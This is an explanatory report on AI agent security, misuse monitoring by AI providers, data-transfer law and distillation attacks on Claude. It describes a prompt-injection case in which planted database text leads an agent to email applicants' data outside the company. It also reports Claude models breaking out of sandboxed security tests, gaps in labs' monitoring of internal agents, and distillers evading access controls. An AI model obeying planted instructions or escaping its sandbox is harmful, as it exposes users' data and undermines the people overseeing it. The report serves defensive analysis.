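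CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates the two jobs more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a short program before it receives any outside data. Other software runs the program, tracks the source of each value and checks the rules before each action. Outside data can affect which existing branch of the program runs, but can't add new steps. The FIDES planner is more flexible because it can open a placeholder when it needs the contents, but its later decisions then count as untrusted.

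### What labelling costs

Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated workplaces, with attacks hidden in the data. Costa and colleagues measured the percentage of tasks that agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed without any attacks.

| Setting | No protection | Labels and rules only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
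| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

In a separate test, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES. Some of the tasks that FIDES failed to complete were ones a secure system ought to refuse. Many banking tasks, for instance, required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want. In other cases the model mixed up the placeholders. A better model helped, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

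CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an unprotected system. Other teams have reported much worse results. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) also found that CaMeL prevented attacks largely by leaving the user's task unfinished, partly because the underlying model didn't reliably write usable programs. Both teams fitted CaMeL into their own test set-ups, so their results may understate what it can do, but an organisation that adopted it would also have to fit it into its own systems.

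*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its policy checks switched on. An organisation that wants to keep data confidential needs these checks on, because they control who may receive the data.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these are unfair to labelling, because in practice people approve an unprotected agent's important actions one by one instead of letting it act freely. When the team counted only tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone, an ordinary agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% and FIDES completed 50.1%. PRUDENTIA, the team's version of FIDES, reached 59.1% because its planner is given the rules and aims to avoid breaking them.

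The argument is persuasive because human approval is a weak safeguard. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests pile up. The paper's system applies labels to the commands that agents run on a computer, and stores each file's labels with the file so that they still apply the next day. On office-type tasks, users gave 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than with a permissive sandbox (a restricted area where the agent runs), but the share of tasks completed fell by 7.9 percentage points.

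Protecting an agent can also take a lot of computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. A design based on CaMeL added 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent used, and one based on FIDES added 29.6 times as many.

The tracking also has gaps. For example, a program might change a value from "yes" to "no" only if someone's salary is below a certain level. If the value is still "yes" at the end, that reveals that the salary is not below that level. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL misses this kind of leak because it labels only the changes that happen. FIDES is not designed to track secrets that affect an agent's choices in this way, because doing so would block too much useful work.

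Labels can also disappear when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data, but the third agent received it as part of its instructions, treated it as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately.

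For a company that uses someone else's model, the most important limitation may be that Costa and colleagues don't count a request to the model as an outward action. If the model runs on another company's machines, the payroll file leaves the organisation as soon as the model reads it, before the agent tries to email anyone. The organisation would have to treat the model's host as a recipient and check the labels before each request. It would also need to label its files correctly. None of this would stop an employee from copying text into a chatbot on her phone.

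### Legal duties that depend on tracking

The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties for many systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to National Law Review, this date applies to uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, while systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

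Deployers have to keep only the logs they control, so if a hiring tool runs on its supplier's servers, the employer may hold very little. The logs should help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but they don't have to record everywhere an applicant's data went. They might help explain why a tool rejected someone, but they wouldn't show that a recruiter had pasted that person's CV into a personal chatbot.

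The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, comes closer to requiring organisations to map their data flows. An organisation may send personal data outside the European Economic Area only if the European Commission considers the destination's protection adequate, if safeguards such as standard contract clauses are in place, or under narrow exceptions. Access from outside the area counts as a transfer even if the files stay in Europe. To comply, a company needs to know where its AI supplier runs the model, which other firms the supplier uses and whether support staff in another country can open the logs. It can't check this for tools that staff use without its knowledge.

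A US Justice Department rule restricts access to large sets of sensitive personal data by certain foreign countries and by companies and people linked to them. The countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela (Farmer and Andres, 2025, *Early Lawsuits Highlight Risks to Companies Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule*). The whole rule has been in force since 6 October 2025, and it covers routine employment, supplier and investment deals as well as sales of data (White & Case, 2026). It applies to health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even if the records are encrypted or the names are removed.

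An American hospital group that hired a Chinese-owned AI company to process that many patients' records would therefore have to meet federal security requirements. It would also need a yearly independent audit and a way to identify and verify its data flows and the suppliers that receive the data, according to Riley, in *Rule Protecting Sensitive Data From Foreign Threats Takes Force*. The *Data security program cheat sheet* gives the maximum civil fine as $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

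### How a regulator would notice a breach

Regulators mostly learn of breaches involving AI when somebody reports them. The GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach that is likely to put people at risk, but the 72 hours start only when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority said it had received several reports of employees entering personal data into chatbots, including one about patients' medical data at a doctors' practice. In Victoria, the child protection department itself reported the case to the commissioner. An organisation that monitors AI use poorly will notice fewer breaches, so a low number of reports is weak evidence that breaches are rare.

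Even a formal investigation may depend on what the company knows about its own systems. The Irish regulator spent years examining whether TikTok had unlawfully let staff in China access European users' data. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok said it didn't store this data in China. In April 2025, shortly before the regulator fined it €530 million, TikTok disclosed that it had found some of the data stored there.

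Other breaches may surface through a complaint, a whistleblower or a lawsuit. Farmer and Andres describe early cases in which private plaintiffs relied on the American rule. The rule's yearly audits give the Justice Department a better chance of finding problems that nobody has complained about. But an auditor will probably start from the company's own list of data flows, which won't include a chatbot the company doesn't know about.

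## What can an AI company see of how its models are used?

The company that runs a chatbot has records of how it is used that its customers' auditors lack. But the largest providers receive far more text than their staff could read, and that text often doesn't show what the user intends to do with the answer.

### From a prompt to a banned account

Monitoring starts with the account. The provider may have little more on a consumer than an email address, a payment card and the internet addresses the person has connected from. A business's software identifies itself with an API key, a secret string of characters that it sends with each request. As in the hospital example, the provider can identify the paying customer from the key, but not the person who wrote the prompt.

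The provider usually logs the prompt and the answer, along with the time and the account. It also runs classifiers, smaller models that recognise particular kinds of content, often while the main model is still generating the answer. Each classifier produces a score, and the provider sets the score at which its systems block the answer or flag the conversation for review.

Some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of spying and extortion campaigns, in which any one request may look like ordinary programming. Software therefore compares requests over time and looks for accounts that seem to belong to the same person or group, for example because they share a payment card or unusual wording.

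People then review some of what the software flags. Under the rules for Anthropic's most capable models, no employee can read a business customer's stored conversations by default. If the automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter.

Investigators take on the serious cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that gets its leads from the company's own detectors, partners and public sources. The team works out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. It then bans the accounts, uses the case to improve the classifiers, and sometimes shares its findings with governments and other companies.

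### How long the logs last

A provider can compare only the requests it has kept. The table gives the main terms for businesses in November 2026, from OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *Covered Models* and the retention page quoted above.

| Service | How long the host keeps prompts and answers | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention | Not at all, with exceptions | No one but the customer |
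| Claude Fable 5.2, bought from Anthropic | 30 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2, through Claude Platform on AWS | 30 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2, through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud | 30 days | Amazon or Google |

Either company may keep text for longer if the law requires it or a safety problem calls for it.

Zero retention means that the provider processes a request and then discards the text. OpenAI offers it only to customers it has approved, and makes them responsible for how their own users behave. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for a person to check if a classifier suspects that it shows child sexual abuse. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can also notify a customer that zero retention no longer applies to certain models, and then store and read the conversations that its classifiers flag. Some features can't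 work without storage, so Anthropic keeps any file that a customer uploads through its file service until the customer deletes it, regardless of their retention agreement.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5, because it wanted to look for patterns across requests. Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic has since let eligible businesses use these models with zero retention for their own internal work, until it finishes a new system that stores the logs with the customer. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June rule still applies to subscribers that are not large businesses. Classifiers check each request as it arrives, with or without retention, but with zero retention Anthropic can't go back to earlier requests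 when it notices something odd.

Buying a model through another company's cloud affects who can investigate how it is used. Amazon holds a hospital's notes if the hospital uses Claude through Bedrock, but Anthropic would hold them if it used Claude Platform on AWS, even though AWS is Amazon's cloud. If someone used Claude through both Bedrock and Anthropic's website, each company would hold part of the record, and neither could tell from its own logs that both parts came from the same person.

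Courts can override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted. The order did not affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had not stored their text. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. In November 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers suing it 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld this in January 2026.

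### Why most alarms are false

A provider's misuse classifier, like the office filter that checks staff prompts for confidential data, raises mostly false alarms, and the provider's problem is worse because serious misuse is so rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million conversations with a model are harmful, and the classifier detects 95% of these with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 950 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. If a second, independent review of the flagged conversations also detects 95% of the harmful ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%, about 900 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones remain flagged.

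| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the second review | about 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

If there are *h* harmful and *n* harmless conversations, and the classifier has a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*, the share of its alarms that are correct is *dh* / (*dh* + *fn*). Here *n* is so large that *fn* is much larger than *dh*, even though *f* is tiny.

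At ten minutes each, the classifier's alarms would take about nine people a year to review. The second list would take two people about a month. But if the provider banned everyone on that list without investigating further, more than half of the bans would be mistakes.

The second review helps this much only if its errors are independent of the classifier's. Both stages might wrongly flag a crime novelist's murder scene for the same reason. If the second review wrongly confirmed 10% of the harmless conversations the classifier flagged, 10,000 would remain alongside the 900 harmful ones. The classifier in the example is also better than some real ones. When Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers against requests for dangerous weapons knowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 380,000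 more refusals in 100 million conversations.

Anthropic ran a two-stage search of logs from its own tests and training in 2026. Claude models had broken into outside computers during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. That search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, so a more accurate reviewer would not have caught it either. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

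A classifier's misses are harder to measure than its false alarms. Staff can check a sample of the alarms, but they would have to read far more than a million randomly chosen unflagged conversations to find ten harmful ones. Companies therefore have to test their classifiers largely on harmful conversations they wrote themselves or caught in some other way, and these may not resemble the ones the classifiers miss. Problems can go unnoticed for a long time. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

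### Looking at conversations in bulk

A classifier finds only the kinds of misuse that its makers thought of. To learn what else people were doing with Claude, Anthropic built Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in a 2024 paper of the same name. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and extracts features such as the topic, the language and the user's task. Its instructions are to leave out names and other identifying details.
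2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
3. A model writes a title and a summary for each group and sorts the groups into broader categories.
4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify someone.

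An analyst can then browse the groups without opening a conversation. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the team already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Clio may be less accurate on real conversations, which wander more than artificial ones.

Clio found activity that classifiers had missed, including a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together the conversations formed an obvious group. Clio also exposed false alarms, such as classifiers flagging Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about combat.

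Clio discards small groups of conversations to protect privacy, which also hides the rarest cases. If three people in a month ask for help with a nerve agent, Clio will probably discard their group. A summary of a large group can't show which of its members meant harm, or what any of them did next. For safety investigations, Anthropic lets a few authorised employees trace a group back to individual accounts, which reduces users' privacy.

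Clio's privacy protection depends on models following instructions and on a minimum group size, and it has no mathematical guarantee. Daogao Liu and colleagues at Google proposed a stricter system, Urania, in 2025. It adds random noise to the results so that any one conversation can barely change them. The noise also makes the results less detailed, especially for small groups.

### What investigators find

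The companies' own threat reports are the best public evidence of what these methods catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, propaganda, surveillance and weapons development.

In one case, a group used Claude to help spy on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom the American and British governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group stole emails from makers of drone parts and spent several days figuring out how a drone's vision system worked. In another case, suspected members of the extortion gang ShinyHunters broke into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records.

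Anthropic could describe these operations in such detail partly because the attackers had used agents. When an agent carries out a break-in, the log may contain the commands it ran, the names of the victims and some of the stolen data, which is much more than the log of someone asking a chatbot about network security would show. As criminals hand more of their work to hosted agents, the companies that host them may see more of the crime.

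An AI company can know what was done through an account without knowing who did it. The ShinyHunters suspects stole several companies' AI keys and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The account for that key belonged to the company it was stolen from, so even a thorough identity check would have confirmed that the customer was a real business.

Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and novel, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like, and nobody can count the operations that the company missed. It found no hacking with Claude Fable or its more restricted sister model, Mythos, and says their safeguards greatly limit how much they will help hackers. The safeguards may well explain why it found none. But Fable 5 came out only in June, so attackers had less than three months to try it, and any hacking that went undetected would not appear in the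 report.

### What a conversation leaves out

A log records a user's words, which may not reveal the user's purpose. A request to find flaws in a website, for example, reads the same whether the user plans to report them or exploit them. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have earned "bug bounties", which companies pay for reports of security flaws, from two firms that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

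Reviewers face the same uncertainty over violence. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Canada over conversations about violence. Employees discussed telling the police, but the company decided the chats did not show a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then discovered the user had opened a second account after the ban. Before the shooting, reviewers had to distinguish this user from others who wrote about violence and never hurt anyone. A rule that caught more real threats would also have sent police to more innocent people's homes.

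A provider sees even less of a project that someone divides between accounts or companies. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can complete harmful tasks by combining models that would each fail or refuse alone. The more capable model receives only requests that look harmless, so its provider could have no reason to act even with perfect logs and classifiers. Providers share leads with one another, but someone must first notice suspicious activity.

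### Monitoring that staff can't read

Nearly everything in a provider's logs comes from people who have done nothing wrong, and some of it concerns their illnesses, debts and marriages. In the example with 100 million conversations, staff who checked every conversation the classifier flagged would read about 105 harmless ones for each harmful one. Ansari notes that monitoring each request affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run does. Stored conversations can also leak or be disclosed to the opposing side in a lawsuit.

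OpenAI and Anthropic responded in 2026 with systems that look for patterns without showing the text to their staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced one called Private Safety Processing. The text stays on storage the customer controls, and automated systems examine related requests together. When they detect a risk, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI is also developing a version that keeps the text on its own storage, encrypted with keys that its employees don't have.

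Anthropic's version also leaves the logs in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or signs that someone has stolen a key. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the alerts go straight to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic needs to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must then find people to review the alerts.

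Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose key has been stolen or whose employee is misusing its account. But it works badly when the customer is the wrongdoer, because the alert then goes to the person it is about. OpenAI's system handles this case better because OpenAI can suspend a customer based on the signal. However, its staff can't read the conversation to check whether the alarm is false unless the customer shares it. Because many first-stage alarms are false, customers will depend heavily on the accuracy of automated reviewers they can't inspect.

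Commercial pressure encourages providers to monitor less. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI offering businesses its most advanced models without the storage that Anthropic required. A provider that insists on reading more than its rivals do may lose customers whose use it wants to monitor.

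### What reaches outsiders

Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what the companies decide to publish. In late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI let independent evaluators inside.

Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

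OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In November, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, and disagree with Anthropic. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's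 models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers know what METR thinks and roughly why, but they can't check most of the reasoning.

METR had already raised doubts about Anthropic's monitoring in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Older terms let the company block publication of the review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling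 out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That judgement concerned how Anthropic monitors models working inside the company, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the company monitors customers. It does suggest that a company's public account can make its monitoring look better than it is. METR found gaps at OpenAI too. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports an estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. Monitoring internal agents ought to be easier than monitoring customers, because a company has more control over its own agents.

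The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel AI companies to answer its questions, whereas evaluators work inside them by invitation. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies reportedly received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

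The commission is using its power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can ask whether a company monitored its models as well as it told customers it did. But it has no technical standard for how good the monitoring should be. It also generally has to keep what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so for now the public has learned more from METR's redacted reports than from the government's subpoenas.

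## How well can access be limited to permitted users?

A provider would have less misuse to look for in its logs if it gave access only to people it had reason to trust. Providers use several checks to decide whom to trust, each covering a different fact about a customer. The best public evidence of how well these checks work comes from distillation, because rival AI companies have had the money and motive to get around them.

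### What each check establishes

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regional block | The country a connection or payment seems to come from | Who is connecting, and for whom they work |
| Payment check | Someone can pay with this card or account | Whether the payer is the user |
| Identity check | The documents match a real person or company | Who uses the account afterwards |
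| Vetting | The organisation has a plausible need for the model | What each employee does with it |
| Usage cap | Nothing about the person | Whether the same person has other accounts |
| Contract terms | The customer has accepted certain rules | Whether the customer obeys them |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Internet addresses help to enforce the ban on sales in China. But if a company in Singapore opens an account, neither its address nor its payment card will show a parent company in Beijing, so Anthropic has to find out who owns the company.

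Identity checks, often called know-your-customer checks after the banking rules they are modelled on, tell the provider whom to ban or sue. They don't show who is using the account, and they would not have stopped the gang that used a stolen AI key. Stricter checks also burden honest customers. In February 2026, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited these routes most often. These routes also help people with little money or no track record, so students and new companies face much of the extra checking.

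A usage cap applies to each account, so a person can get around it by opening more accounts. If the cap is 1,000 requests a day, someone who wants a million answers within 30 days needs 34 accounts. The cap will slow that person down only if the provider can tell that the 34 accounts belong together. Contract terms have a similar weakness, since they let the provider close an account but don't help it detect a breach.

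### Access for vetted organisations

A provider can vet each customer for its most dangerous models. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave selected organisations the model so they could secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Access to Mythos 5 remains limited to a smaller group.

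A provider with a short list of customers can agree on a purpose with each organisation and contact someone there if the traffic looks odd, but it would struggle to do this for millions of accounts. A short list also tends to favour large institutions. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software used in thousands of products may need help finding its flaws as much as a bank does, but has no security department to vouch for them. Vetting an organisation also doesn't protect its account from a thief or a dishonest employee.

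Vetting one model also does nothing to stop people from copying another that is on general sale.

### The distillation campaigns

To distil a stronger model, a company sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's answers and use the grades in training. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from doing it to build competing products. The American think tank CNAS (2026) points out that AI companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights from theft, but distillation requires only a model's answers.

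In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running distillation campaigns against Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 700 each. A single prompt might only ask Claude to act as a careful data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaign became visible when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

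| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence that linked it to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, skills for agents | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
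| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, shared infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But Anthropic's post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them.

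The evidence also shows who sent the requests more clearly than why they sent them. According to a joint advisory by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), MiniMax's staff also used Claude for ordinary programming. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, but many software companies would also want the latest model. The repetitive prompts and the match with MiniMax's own release plans are harder to explain as innocent use.

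In their September 2026 advisory, the agencies accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. They wrote that all six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of how these companies developed AI. They also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable's safeguards, if they worked, may have kept the most dangerous hacking skills out of that data, but Moonshot could still copy much of what Anthropic was selling to everyone else.

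Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, and the mistake does not undermine their main accusation. If the agencies got some of their evidence from the companies, the advisory is also not a fully independent confirmation of Anthropic's account.

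### The market for resold access

Even a provider that checks every customer's identity may not know who uses its models, because some customers resell access. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes sellers in Beijing who advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each request to Claude or ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. In one office building, six of the roughly 30 tenants were in this business, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

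Many of the buyers seem to be small businesses with ordinary needs. 元变量's *5毛钱“畅用”1亿额度，揭秘token灰产惊人内幕* (2026), a Chinese investigation, follows a former loan broker who now sells access to AI models. His customers include online shops, software developers and makers of short AI-generated dramas, who want one account for many models, a local way to pay and a low price. The services he represents advertise access at 30% of the normal rate. Some discounts come from legitimate bulk purchases, while others come from abuse of accounts and subsidies or from sellers who secretly substitute a cheaper model.

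The market for resold AI access is large and unreliable. Tech星球's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利* reports that one relay service that opened in May 2026 claimed more than 1.7 million registered users within a week. It also describes price wars, leaks of customer data and operators who disappeared with customers' money. Reselling foreign AI services without permission may break Chinese law as well as the provider's terms, and police have detained at least one operator.

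Distillers can hide among these buyers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If Anthropic bans such a network, it also cuts off customers who broke its regional rules but weren't copying its models, such as shopkeepers who wanted help with product descriptions.

A reseller can also look much like a legitimate customer. The chatbot company in the hospital example, for instance, sends many doctors' requests through one account. The provider could require its business customers to identify their own users, but it would then depend on those customers to tell the truth.

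Banning accounts makes resale more expensive without ending it. If a reseller pays $10 to set up each account and the provider bans it after 700 exchanges, replacing it adds about 1.4 cents to the cost of each exchange. A ban after 70 exchanges adds about 14 cents. Providers can therefore raise resellers' costs more by banning accounts early than by banning many accounts late.

### Protecting the model's reasoning

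Anthropic's later defences concentrate on Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. If a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug, the answer may be a single changed line, but the reasoning records which files Claude checked and which explanations it ruled out. A model trained on that reasoning can learn how to look for bugs.

Anthropic compared a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 with one trained on summaries of that reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the defences, gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The first model scored 80.4% and the second 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems.

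API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, because distillers had altered conversations to get at reasoning that Anthropic meant to protect. Older Claude models can't read the newer ones' reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can reuse its reasoning.

Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The first classifier uses little compute and checks every exchange, passing suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The company first built this design for other kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. According to 许's report, the distillation classifier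 has a false-positive rate under 0.1%.

By October 2026, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. It also lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying. Since 24 September, it has charged customers for requests that a safeguard blocks, if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, so a distiller who tries hundreds of ways to extract the reasoning also pays for the failed attempts.

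### What the figures measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, and calls this early evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction. The figure therefore seems to cover only reasoning, and distillers can still train on Claude's final answers.

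Anthropic could count only the distillers it recognised. Suppose distillers were taking 100 million reasoning tokens a day, and Anthropic could link 80 million of those tokens to distillers. If the defences cut the linked tokens to 4 million, Anthropic would measure a fall of 95%. If the other 20 million continued, the real fall would be 76%, from 100 million to 24 million. If distillers also learned to move another 20 million tokens a day into traffic that Anthropic didn't recognise, the real fall would be only 56%, to 44 million.

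Some of these gaps are probably small. A classifier that checks every exchange can block an extraction attempt without knowing who is making it, so the defences may also have stopped distillers that Anthropic never identified. But Anthropic can't see what distillers do with another company's models, and it doesn't hold the logs when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock. It also can't tell whether a rival's next model turns out worse, or whether the rival already had enough data.

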